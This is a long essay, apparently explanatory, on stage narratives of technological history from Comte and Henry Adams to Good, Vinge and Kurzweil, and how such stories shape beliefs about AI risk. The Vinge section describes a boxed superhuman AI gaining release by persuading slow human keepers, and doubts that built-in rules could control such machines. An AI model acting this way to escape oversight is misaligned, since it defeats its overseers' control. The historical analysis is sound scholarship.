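# Stage Narratives of Technology and Beliefs about AI Risk

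## What a stage narrative of technology is

A stage narrative is an account of history as an ordered series of stages, each of which prepares the way for the next. Schoolbooks use a modest form when they divide the distant past into Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages. In a stage narrative of technology, tools and machines bring about each new stage, and the people who tell these narratives often add a future one. Sometimes that future stage is a higher form of mind. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected human thought to converge into a single whole, and some present-day writers expect machines that out-think people.

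Present-day versions rely on two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, so a chess program does not qualify however well it plays. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both definitions are imprecise. "Matches people" could refer to an average adult or to the best specialist in each field, so two observers who agree about everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

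AI risk is the possibility that AI does serious harm. It includes harms already under way, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance, and the possibility that people lose control of a superintelligence and do not survive. Beliefs about AI risk concern how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and whether anyone can do anything about it. Stage narratives bear most directly on the last of these, because someone who is sure that the next stage will arrive whatever people choose has little reason to try to stop it.

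### Teleology and technological determinism

Two other ideas often accompany stage narratives and are easy to confuse. Teleology explains a process by the end toward which it is supposedly heading, as in the claim that history produced writing, printing and computers in order to arrive at machine intelligence. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how societies change. A person can accept either part of this view and reject the other. Determinism also comes in degrees. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994) frames the debate as a question of how far, and by what means, a society's technology determines its political, economic and cultural forms.

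The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended the idea that technology has stages. He argued that a society must pass through the age of the hand-mill before that of the steam-mill, and the age of electricity before that of nuclear power. As evidence, he noted that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps (historians find no electrical experiments in 1500), and that scientists can often predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades later. He attributed this order to limits on what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy because a steam industry needs accurately cast iron cylinders and other industries able to supply the parts.

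Heilbroner admitted that none of this amounted to proof, and he gave no timetable. He was even more cautious about how technology shapes society. He thought a given technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision, but he recommended what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism" and would not predict whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar".

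Heilbroner's essay contains a stage narrative and a mild determinism but no teleology, which shows that the three ideas can be held separately. In his account, the steam-mill comes next because of what people already know and can build, not because history is heading toward it. He also claims a fixed sequence only for societies that want to develop productive technology, so a stage can depend on an earlier one without being inevitable.

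### Forecasts, roadmaps and scales

Many statements about the future of AI resemble stage narratives without being stage narratives. Four invented examples show the differences.

- A dated forecast: "By the end of 2032, an AI system will run a mid-sized company's accounts for a full year without human help."
- A company roadmap: "We will release an assistant that manages a calendar this year, one that manages a project next year, and one that manages a department the year after."
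- A capability scale: "Level 1 systems can complete an hour's work unaided, Level 2 systems a week's work, and Level 3 systems a year's work."
- A claim about history: "Matter gave rise to life, life to mind and mind to machines, and the whole process has been leading to a machine mind greater than our own."

| Statement | Ordered stages, each preparing the next | An end that explains the course | Technology moving by its own logic | What would count against it |
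|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | No | No | No | 2032 ends without such a system |
| Roadmap | Yes, as a plan | Only the company's own aim | No | The company drops or misses a step |
| Scale | Ordered levels, but no claim that anything climbs them | No | No | The levels turn out not to measure anything useful |
| Claim about history | Yes | Yes | Implied, since nobody in it makes a choice | Hard to say, since it has no date |

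The roadmap comes closest to the claim about history, because both have an order and a goal. But a company's managers choose a roadmap's goal and can change their minds. The claim about history attributes the goal to the process itself, so there is no planner who could reconsider it.

A roadmap can turn into something like a stage narrative when its readers forget that people choose its steps. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, danah boyd (2024) describes Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi's work on "projectories" at NASA, where scientists project their present work into the future as though the path were settled. This helps teams cooperate and cope with uncertain funding. boyd is fairly tolerant of the habit at NASA, where budgets and politics limit it, and more worried about AI companies, which face fewer such constraints.

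A scale can change in the same way. Defining Level 3 does not imply that anyone will build a Level 3 system, but a reader who sees that Levels 1 and 2 have been reached may expect Level 3 to come next. That expectation needs a separate argument about costs, methods and intentions, which the scale does not provide.

### Nineteenth-century models and Popper's objection

Three nineteenth-century thinkers supplied models for stories of this kind. Auguste Comte, in *Positive Philosophy* (1832), held that every branch of knowledge passes through three stages. In the theological stage people explain events by supernatural beings, in the metaphysical stage they appeal to abstract forces, and in the scientific or "positive" stage they look only for laws. He called the last stage the mind's "fixed and definite state" and thought the study of society would be the last science to reach it. Georg Wilhelm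 Friedrich Hegel, whose lectures appear in English as *Hegel's Philosophy of History* (1953), divided world history by who knew themselves to be free: one person in the ancient East, some people in Greece and Rome, and finally, through Christianity, all people as such. He saw freedom as history's purpose and thought individuals served that purpose through their private passions, mostly without knowing it. Karl Marx, in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, attributed historical change to material production. In his account, productive forces grow until existing property relations hold them back, and an era of social revolution begins. He listed the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois modes of production as successive epochs, and expected the bourgeois one to be the last built on antagonism. Of the three accounts, Hegel's is the most clearly teleological,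 and Marx's comes closest to technological determinism.

The philosopher Karl Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that history develops by necessity toward a definite end, and he thought this belief both mistaken and dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that scientific predictions normally take the form "if one thing happens, another will follow." Astronomers can predict an eclipse without any "if" only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so the relevant conditions stay the same. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so Popper concluded that our ability to predict eclipses gives us no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

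Popper thought historicists mistook trends for laws of history. A law holds wherever its conditions occur, while a trend is a fact about one period and lasts only as long as the circumstances that sustain it. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of Marx, who noticed that the means of production were accumulating. Nobody should expect that accumulation to continue in a population that is shrinking fast. Nobody can test a supposed law of historical stages on new cases either, because human history has happened only once.

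Popper later argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can know today, by scientific means, what people will discover only tomorrow. A new technology usually embodies new knowledge, so its later stages are especially hard to predict. Heilbroner's belief in general predictions decades ahead is compatible with this argument if it concerns how people will develop knowledge they already have. His belief is less convincing for a stage that depends on discoveries nobody has made, and how far AGI depends on such discoveries is disputed.

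The sociologist Eric Dunning answered Popper on Comte's behalf in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology*. Popper had presented the argument from knowledge as strictly logical, but Dunning pointed out that its first premise, that knowledge strongly shapes history, is a factual claim. Dunning found the premise reasonable, but a crude Marxist would reject it. Dunning also distinguished the content of knowledge from its form. Comte's claim was about the kind of explanation people would come to accept, not about particular discoveries, and Popper's argument does not obviously rule out such a claim. Dunning further objected that Popper concluded too much from the uniqueness of history. If nobody can test a law of historical development, we can conclude only that nobody knows whether one exists, but Popper denied that one does. In Marx's defense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hudelson's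 argument that Marx did not confuse trends with laws in the way Popper alleged.

These replies narrow the objection but do not refute it. Dunning himself allows extending a trend into the future only where there are grounds for thinking that the conditions behind it will last. That is a fair test for claims about AI. Someone who predicts that AI systems will keep improving as long as investors pay for larger computing centres, and as long as larger centres yield better systems, has named conditions that others can check. The invented claim about matter, life, mind and machines includes no such conditions. Popper's argument shows that the earlier stages alone are no evidence that the last one is coming, though the claim could still be true and machine minds may well arrive. The word "inevitable" has several senses, and a claim that uses one of the weaker ones may pass this test.

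### Shared pictures of the future

People can act on a story whether or not it is sound. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls pictures of the future that influence action in this way "sociotechnical imaginaries". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes her definition, which begins "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The idea is that shared pictures of what science and technology can bring influence what institutions fund, regulate and treat as possible.

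An imaginary, unlike a stage narrative, need not have stages. A vision of clean, cheap energy for everyone can guide a ministry without any theory of history. An imaginary must also be shared and backed by institutions, whereas one person can hold a stage narrative. The two overlap when a government or a company adopts a story about the next stage. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Bareis and Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but attached different futures to it. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such pictures can become locked in, because investments have to earn returns and promises have to be kept.

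Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one prominent text from each of three camps: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, people who want to speed up its development, and critics who concentrate on its present harms. They found deterministic assumptions in all three texts, but they use the word "deterministic" broadly. In the text from the first camp, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of disaster unless governments cooperate to halt or restrict AI development, and it wants readers to act. By Popper's distinction, this warning is a conditional prediction, unlike a claim that superintelligence will come whatever anyone does.

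### From story to belief to strategy

The idea that stage narratives matter for AI policy rests on a causal chain. A person takes in a story about where technology is heading. The story changes what that person believes about the next stage, including how likely it is and whether people can affect it. Those beliefs then change the strategy the person follows or supports, which might be to build faster, to regulate, or to practise restraint, meaning to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could build. Someone could be right about one link and wrong about the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

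The story has its own history, and the evidence for it comes from texts. To show that an older author influenced a newer one, a historian looks for a citation, a letter or a record of what the newer author read. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because people who draw on the same knowledge can reach the same idea independently, as Heilbroner observed of inventors.

Surveys are the easiest way to study the link from story to belief. They can show whether people who think advanced AI is bound to come also feel less able to influence it, but they cannot easily show which belief came first or whether a third factor, such as general pessimism about politics, produced both. Randomised experiments deal with that problem. Researchers assign participants by chance to read either a text that presents AI as inevitable or a comparable text that does not, then ask both groups the same questions. If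 the groups are large enough, a clear difference in the answers comes from the texts. The method's weakness is that a few minutes of reading may have less effect than years of hearing the same story, or an effect that fades within a week.

The link from belief to strategy is the hardest to observe. An experiment can measure whether participants say they would support a pause in AI development, but what a company or government does also depends on money, rivals and law. The best evidence would be records of decisions, such as minutes, memos and budgets, that show the reasons people gave at the time and the alternatives they considered.

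People may also choose a strategy first and then tell a stage narrative to justify it. boyd notes that venture capitalists like to hear deterministic claims in sales pitches, and that critics of technology have a similar incentive to make them, because dire predictions appeal to funders and make good opinion pieces. This is one observer's account, not a measurement, but it is reason enough not to assume that a company's stage narrative caused its plans. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas they found in texts reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the press or some other route. They suggest interviews, which would help, although officials may later give reasons they did not have when they made a decision.

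## Stage narratives of mind and machine, 1909 to 1955

Comte's sequence ended with a scientific way of explaining the world. In the first half of the twentieth century, several writers added later stages in which thought would outgrow the human body or reach some limit. Most of them wrote before anyone had built an electronic computer, and none forecast AI in today's sense. They already disagreed about how much of the future anyone could choose.

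### Adams and the law of squares

The American historian Henry Adams borrowed the central idea of *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909) from physical chemistry. A phase is a form of a substance, such as ice, liquid water or steam, and the substance changes phase at a critical point that depends on temperature and pressure. Adams supposed that human thought also changes phase this way. He replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull that nature's powers exert on the mind, and temperature with acceleration. He admitted that Willard Gibbs, the physicist whose rule he was adapting, had meant something else by "phase". He took the idea that thought passes through phases from Comte but set aside Comte's own divisions.

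Adams placed a phase of animal instinct before human thought. The Religious Phase then ran from the first human beings to about 1600, when people explained their fate by unseen powers. The Mechanical Phase was the age of Galileo, Newton and the steam engine. The Electric Phase opened with the dynamo, and in it physics moved beyond what an ordinary person could follow. The last would be the Ethereal Phase, named after the ether, the medium that physicists then supposed to fill all space. Adams expected thought in this phase to deal only with itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics.

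He needed a rate of change to date the phases. He estimated that the power at society's disposal had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, roughly a thousandfold increase. He compared this with the comet of 1843, which rounded the sun at about 350 miles a second, and found that even the comet accelerated too slowly to match it. He then tried a rule he associated with electricity, the "law of squares", under which each phase moves at the square of the average speed of the one before. Each phase therefore lasts the square root of the number of years its predecessor lasted.

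| Phase | If the Mechanical Phase ended in 1900 | If it ended in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years, to 1600 | 160,000 years, to 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years, to 1900 | 400 years, to 2000 |
| Electric | 17.3 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | 4.2 years, to 1921 | 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

Adams's arithmetic is correct. He rounded the Electric Phase to seventeen and a half years and placed the limit of thought in 1921. He also allowed that a physicist might extend the Mechanical Phase by a century, which would move the limit to about 2025. He called the effect of this change negligible. The length of the last phase barely changes, but the end date moves by more than a hundred years.

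The rule itself has a worse fault, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams counted in years. In months, 300 years becomes 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The Ethereal Phase then lasts under eight months, and thought reaches its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote. Counting in decades puts the limit in 1978, and counting in centuries puts it in about 2205. Repeated square roots also approach one, not zero, so every later phase would last a little over a year and the series would never end. Adams reached an end only because he separately assumed that nothing can be subtler than thought about thought.

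He wrote that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he invited physicists to assign new values if his did not fit the facts. He suggested that at the limit, thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as water's change into vapour. Both of his dates have passed without an obvious limit to thought, but he described the end state so loosely that the prediction is hard to refute.

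Adams's theory left almost no room for human choice. He imagined an ape of a hundred thousand years ago wondering what its species would become. It would have wished to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, but could not have wished to become a mathematician. An outside attraction nonetheless drew it into the next phase, and Adams thought human wishes had as little effect. The editor's preface to his autobiography, the *Education* (1918), signed by Henry Cabot Lodge, connects this theory with his conduct. If the theory was right, a teacher was "at best helpless" and silence was a sign of good sense, so Adams preferred to leave the book unpublished.

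### Two noospheres

Teilhard de Chardin welcomed the movement that Adams only tried to measure. *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, by the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, describes a diary entry that Teilhard wrote at the front around the start of 1918, while serving as a stretcher-bearer. Looking at the moon over the trenches, he foresaw a day when the Earth too would be dead and white. He was certain that intelligence could survive this if it had escaped human flesh long before.

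Teilhard built this conviction into a theory of evolution in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which he finished in the late 1930s. The Catholic Church forbade him to publish it, and it appeared only in 1955, after his death. Chris Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, lists the theory's six stages: the development of the earth, of life, of brains, of humankind, of the noosphere and of a cosmic consciousness, which Teilhard also called Christogenesis. The noosphere is a web of human thought that encircles the planet like "a new skin" and tightens as people communicate more. Evolution tends toward greater complexity and, with it, greater consciousness, and this tendency drives the sequence. The sequence ends at the Omega Point, where thought reaches complete unity.

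In later essays, Teilhard de Chardin defended the idea as biology. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he argued that active evolution had continued after the human species appeared and was entering a new phase through human society. According to a note to *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he did not mean to replace the theological account of human destiny, and his account conflicts with it no more than palaeontology conflicts with the Creation. Clément Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, dates the essay to 1947 and gives its subtitle as "A Plausible Biological Interpretation of Human History", though the English version omits "plausible".

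Fossils can show that nervous systems grew more complex in some lines of descent, but not that the minds at the end of one line will merge, as Teilhard forecast. Anyone who infers the merger from the fossils is treating a trend as a law, the mistake Popper described. Moynihan judges that Teilhard's confidence in the forecast was religious at root, though whether such an origin discredits an idea is a separate question.

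Teilhard accepted that the old humanity would not survive the change. In a passage that Moynihan quotes, he calls for the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind" and compares the new form to a tumour that buds off from humanity, pushes it aside and takes its place. This comes close to succession, in which machines replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, except that Teilhard's successor grows out of humanity itself. He still gave people an active part in the process. In *On The Probable Coming of an 'Ultra-Humanity'* he wrote that only human beings know that they know, and that this lets them foresee the future, invent, and regulate evolution. But if Moynihan is right that Teilhard thought the rise of intelligence unstoppable, people could only help to steer it.

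The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky used the word "noosphere" in a more earthly sense. In a 1943 passage reproduced in *The Noospheric Concept of Evolution, Globalization and Big History*, he called it the last of many stages in the history of the biosphere, the part of the planet that living things occupy and alter. His noosphere is the state the planet reaches when human thought and work become strong enough to reshape it. He was an atheist, and his account has no Omega Point.

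Vernadsky was inconsistent about how much humanity's future depends on human choice. In one passage he claimed that democratic ideals were in tune with geological processes and the law of nature, so people could face the future with confidence, and then added: "It is in our hands." If nature guarantees the outcome, human choice seems to have no role. Elsewhere he made the outcome conditional. *Vladimir Ivanovich Vernadsky* (2013), an article for the 150th anniversary of his birth, quotes him as promising humanity a huge future if it does not use its mind and work for self-destruction. Times Higher Education's *An early fan of Mother Earth from Mother Russia* likewise describes a destiny that depends on people recognising their responsibility and acting on it.

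The two men had some contact with each other's ideas. According to the introductory matter in the English translation of Vernadsky's *The Biosphere* (1926), Teilhard and the philosopher Edouard Le Roy knew of the lectures Vernadsky gave at the Sorbonne in 1922–23. This does not show which ideas either man took from the other.

Teilhard's later influence is better documented. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote an admiring introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. In a 2011 blog post also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, a former IBM employee recalls a company speaker saying in the 1960s that the earth had passed through a geosphere and a biosphere and was entering the noosphere, and that the computer industry's purpose was to help bring it about. This is one person's memory of a talk decades earlier, but it shows a stage narrative becoming a company's sense of mission.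 Wiley describes a wider revival in the 1990s, when *Wired* and several books on technology presented Teilhard as a prophet of the internet. He also finds that Teilhard's stages closely match those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book on the singularity never mentions Teilhard.

### Haldane against Russell

Governments and employers, which have little to do with either noosphere, were the main subject of an exchange in Britain in the 1920s. In a talk to a Cambridge society in February 1923, published as *Daedalus* (1924), the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane asked whether science was turning against the people who made it. He recalled the novelist Samuel Butler's vision of engines that take over human activities one after another and finally oust humanity from mastery of the planet.

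Haldane then asked whether anyone could stop research. He thought that a sufficiently universal protest could still do so, since science was a very recent activity, but he did not expect one. Capitalists would protect scientists because their work was profitable, rival nations would not give up the advantages of research, and the Labour Party had included support for research in its programme. Even a worldwide collapse of civilisation would probably only postpone the problem for a few thousand years. The point about nations resembles the later race argument, which holds that restraint is pointless because others will build the technology anyway. Haldane, though, based his point on the economic and national systems of his time, and he said that it held only as long as they did.

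His stages are conquests, first of space and time, then of matter, then of the human body and other living things, and finally of "the dark and evil elements" in the human soul. He thought people would never complete any of them. To illustrate the stages, he invented an essay by an undergraduate 150 years in the future. In the essay, scientists produce the first child grown outside the womb in 1951. By the essayist's day, women bear fewer than 30 percent of British children, and a small selected group become the parents of the next generation.

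In Haldane's account, the conquests lead to moral improvement because applied science magnifies an injustice until ordinary people can no longer bear it and abolish it. His main evidence was war. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries, he argued, but chemists and inventors developed modern weapons that made it so destructive that governments had to form the League of Nations. He likewise expected his artificial wombs to be intolerable under the existing relations between classes and sexes, and so to force those relations to change.

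In *Icarus* (1924), the philosopher Bertrand Russell rejected Haldane's optimism. He feared that science would serve the power of dominant groups. In his view, it had given people more means to satisfy their desires without improving those desires. He compared people to domestic dogs that overeat because they have inherited the appetite of hungry wolves, and saw fighting as the human equivalent. He argued that people had used the productivity they gained from science first to support a larger population, then to live more comfortably, and finally to wage war.

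Russell's argument depends on who controls an invention after its inventors have finished with it. He pointed out that reformers imagine people like themselves in charge, but in practice the average official ends up running the reform. A state that could choose who became parents would not choose the types that scientists admired. It might well choose prime ministers and bishops, and sterilise rebels on the ground that opposition to the government proved imbecility. A state that could control emotion with injections would make the rulers' children inclined to command and everyone else's inclined to obey.

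He saw no technical solution and concluded that "Science is no substitute for virtue". He imagined physiologists who had learned to make people kind and planned to kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence. The physiologists, he argued, would carry out the plan only if they were already kind, and otherwise would sell their skill to the army.

The two men's views were closer than their titles suggest. Haldane did not think science guaranteed a good outcome. He called the prospect hopeful only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers, and said nobody could tell whether mankind would survive them. Russell thought technology had a good deal of influence. He argued that telegraphs, railways and cheap newspapers had concentrated power in a few hands, and that the world would soon be technically ready to become a single economic unit. Both expected that any world government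 would come through war. Russell tentatively hoped that one group, such as the United States, would dominate everyone else and gradually grow less tyrannical, but he was not sure this would be better than collapse.

Haldane and Russell disagreed about whether danger makes people wiser. Haldane's example looks weaker in hindsight, since the League failed to prevent a second world war, but he had allowed for "another world-war or two" before most people were convinced. This makes his claim difficult to test, because he could count each new war as part of the lesson. Russell's claim that collective passions are mainly evil is equally sweeping. He supports it with examples of rivalry, such as businessmen who, like football teams, would rather beat a rival than cooperate and achieve more. His narrower point, that the people who develop a technology seldom decide how others use it, does not depend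 on this view of human nature.

### Bernal's mechanised minds

The physicist and Marxist J. D. Bernal had read both books. His *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) opens with a contrast between "the future of desire and the future of fate". The first is what people hope for, which religion had placed in heaven and modern reformers in society. The second is what will happen regardless, and Bernal thought human reason had never learned to keep the two apart. He warned that wishes distort predictions of the near future most, because people care about it, while predictions of the distant future go wrong because people treat accidental features of their own society as permanent.

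Bernal extrapolated from the trends of his day, and then from its knowledge, in one field at a time while holding the others constant, and afterwards combined the results. The fields, named in the book's title, were physical nature, the body, and the confused desires that work against people from within. He conceded that an unforeseeable discovery might change the whole course of development, an objection Popper would later press. He went ahead because the only alternative was to make no predictions at all. Unlike Adams, who gave a date, Bernal gave odds, and he thought his scheme, or something like it, had "about an even chance".

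Bernal's scheme mainly concerns minds. He thought the body wasteful, reckoning that a civilised worker's limbs consume nine-tenths of the energy in his food, while the growing complexity of life demands more of the brain. The first step, an idea he credited to Haldane, was birth in an artificial womb. A person would then spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons would next move the brain into a short cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. The brain might then live for 300 or even 1,000 years.

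Bernal argued that once surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect one brain to another. He expected such links to become permanent and to produce compound minds, whose members would share memories and feelings but keep some individuality. These minds would outlive their members as new brains replaced old ones. Synthetic parts would gradually replace the living cells until little of the original human tissue remained, and consciousness might eventually disperse into atoms that communicate by radiation, or turn into light. Bernal's thinking machine is a human being whose parts have been replaced piece by piece, not an independent machine mind. He expected people to build artificial life as an aid and to let it evolve freely only in experiments.

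Bernal thought none of this had to happen, because people could stop wanting it. If psychology taught them to satisfy their simpler desires, humanity might settle permanently into an idyllic life of eating, friendship, dancing and song. Or the public might turn against the machines. Bernal admitted that he felt some disgust at his own predictions and expected others to feel more. So far the mechanisers had always won, because each change gave more power to the people who made it, but he thought a severe crisis in industrial society could reverse the balance.

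A third possibility was that humanity would split. Bernal pictured a class of scientists and technicians, perhaps ten percent of the population, who altered themselves while everyone else lived in comfort and left the machinery to them. He thought this might fulfil both "the dreams of Dædalus and the doom of Icarus". He argued against Russell that existing rulers could not hold such a state together, because they would grow inefficient and the intelligent people they excluded would revolt. He thought scientists could, as long as they kept extending their power over nature.

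Bernal saw two obstacles to the split. Science needed recruits and money from the whole population, and scientists felt loyal to the rest of humanity and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it. He expected both obstacles to weaken with time, and warned that scientists "are not masters of the destiny of science", since their discoveries might force them into positions they would never have chosen. By the time the majority noticed something terrifying, it would be too late for them to act. The altered group might emigrate into space and leave the Earth as a "human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants would not know they were in one. If both groups had to share a planet, the altered group might instead reduce the number of unaltered humans in what he called self-defence.

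Bernal ended by asking whether people, who were beginning to see the future as a function of their own action, would turn away from it or change their desires to suit it. A reviewer in the Taranaki Daily News (*The Man of the Future*, 1929) asked more bluntly whether man was master of his fate if people did not want this future. Bernal was less sure of the book by 1968, when he wrote a foreword for the 1970 edition. He still thought the chapter on desire was the most important, but he found it too dependent on Freud and thought the concluding chapters needed the most alteration.

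Bernal's influence on two later authors is documented. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D*, the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged his influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937). The physicist Freeman Dyson devoted a lecture to Bernal's book, *The World, The Flesh and the Devil* (1972), and took a very optimistic view of the uses of science.

### Who chooses, and when

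Adams, Teilhard, Haldane and Bernal all describe history as a sequence in which the power of thought grows, and none of them treats present-day humans as its final product. Russell accepts that power grows but denies that this growth leads anywhere in particular. He thinks the same discovery can serve good or bad purposes, so a sequence of discoveries doesn't show whether things are getting better.

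These writers disagree more widely about choice, and much of the disagreement is about who does the choosing. In Adams's theory, nobody does. Teilhard gives humanity as a whole a part in the process, and Vernadsky adds the power to wreck it. Haldane doubts that the public will stop research, but he leaves the public to decide what morality will govern the results. Russell thinks the choice lies with whoever holds office. Bernal thinks the desires of ordinary people matter a great deal at first, then less and less as a small group gains the means to go on without them.

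Vernadsky, Haldane and Bernal also name circumstances in which their preferred future would not arrive, from self-destruction to a loss of desire, which gives readers something to act on. Adams names none. Only Bernal puts a time limit on choice. In his account, the majority could refuse the next stage while it still depended on their labour and taxes, but not later.

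## The intelligence explosion and the singularity

Bernal imagined future minds that began as people, with surgeons replacing their parts one at a time. After engineers built electronic computers, a few mathematicians began to expect a higher mind that had never been a person. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

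### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good explained how this might happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument has five steps.

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
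4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute because the definition in step 1 is so demanding. As the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010), if people built the machine, and it is better than people at building machines, then it can build something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

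Step 4 is less certain than Good's "unquestionably" suggests. A machine that could design a better successor may lack the materials or electricity to build it, or may not try to. The improvements may also shrink. If the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and each later gain is half the previous one, no machine will be more than about 21 percent better than the first, so an explosion requires gains that shrink more slowly.

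Chalmers separates this argument from one about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and machines take over that work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ... adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

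Chalmers also restates Good's argument more carefully. He argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, then AI more intelligent than any person, then AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others. He qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disaster, disinclination or active prevention. After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers had refused to define his terms. The published paper does define the stages, but only by comparison with people, and Chalmers concedes that the argument assumes intelligence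 can be measured and compared across systems.

People often leave out the proviso in step 5 when they repeat the argument, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The condition is odd because people would have to trust the machine's advice about control before they had any control. Good still wanted people to build the machine soon, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on it. Rough Type's *The last invention* connects this claim with the threat of nuclear war. Good also thought that someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't refute the argument, because its five steps include no date.

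### Vinge's avalanche and Moravec's children

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. According to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, he thought accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann was probably thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge made superhuman intelligence the essential element of the singularity.

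He saw four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Having several routes made him more confident that it would happen. Based mainly on the steady growth of computer power, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge then asked whether the singularity could be avoided, and began with the possibility that machines cannot think at all. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than scientists generally believed, which might leave computers ten billion times too weak. Unlike Adams, Vinge gave readers a sign to watch for. He wrote that if the minority was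 right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come.

If machines can think, however, Vinge believed the Singularity could not be prevented. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Work would continue even if every government feared it, because automation brings such large economic, military and artistic advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. The only bans he mentioned were fictional. This is the race argument in nearly its modern form. Haldane had limited his version to the economic and national systems of his own day, while Vinge based his on humans' "natural competitiveness".

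Vinge also doubted that people could control superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed locking such machines away and examining their results. To show why this would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each day for the keepers would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that would lead to release. He thought rules built into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its rivals, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

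Yet Vinge thought people could still influence the singularity by choosing its initial conditions. He recommended more work on "intelligence amplification", such as mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments. He had hoped this would be clearly safer than building independent machines, but by the end of the essay he claimed only that it might provide more options. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors.

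Moravec expected engineers to build humanity's successors, whereas Teilhard's new humanity was to grow out of the old one and Bernal's minds were to start in human bodies. In a passage from his 1999 book *Robot*, which Kurzweil (2005) quotes in *The Singularity Is Near*, Moravec calls the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs" and "children of our minds", machines that learn human skills and share human goals and values. Some later writers welcome this kind of succession. The word "children" makes it sound like an ordinary passing of generations. Moravec also takes for granted the control that Good had made a condition, since nobody has to work out how to control a machine that already shares human values.

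### Kurzweil's six epochs

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil places the singularity at the end of a history that begins just after the Big Bang. He divides this history into six epochs by where the most advanced information is stored.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Technology |
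| 4. Technology | Hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, including intelligence |
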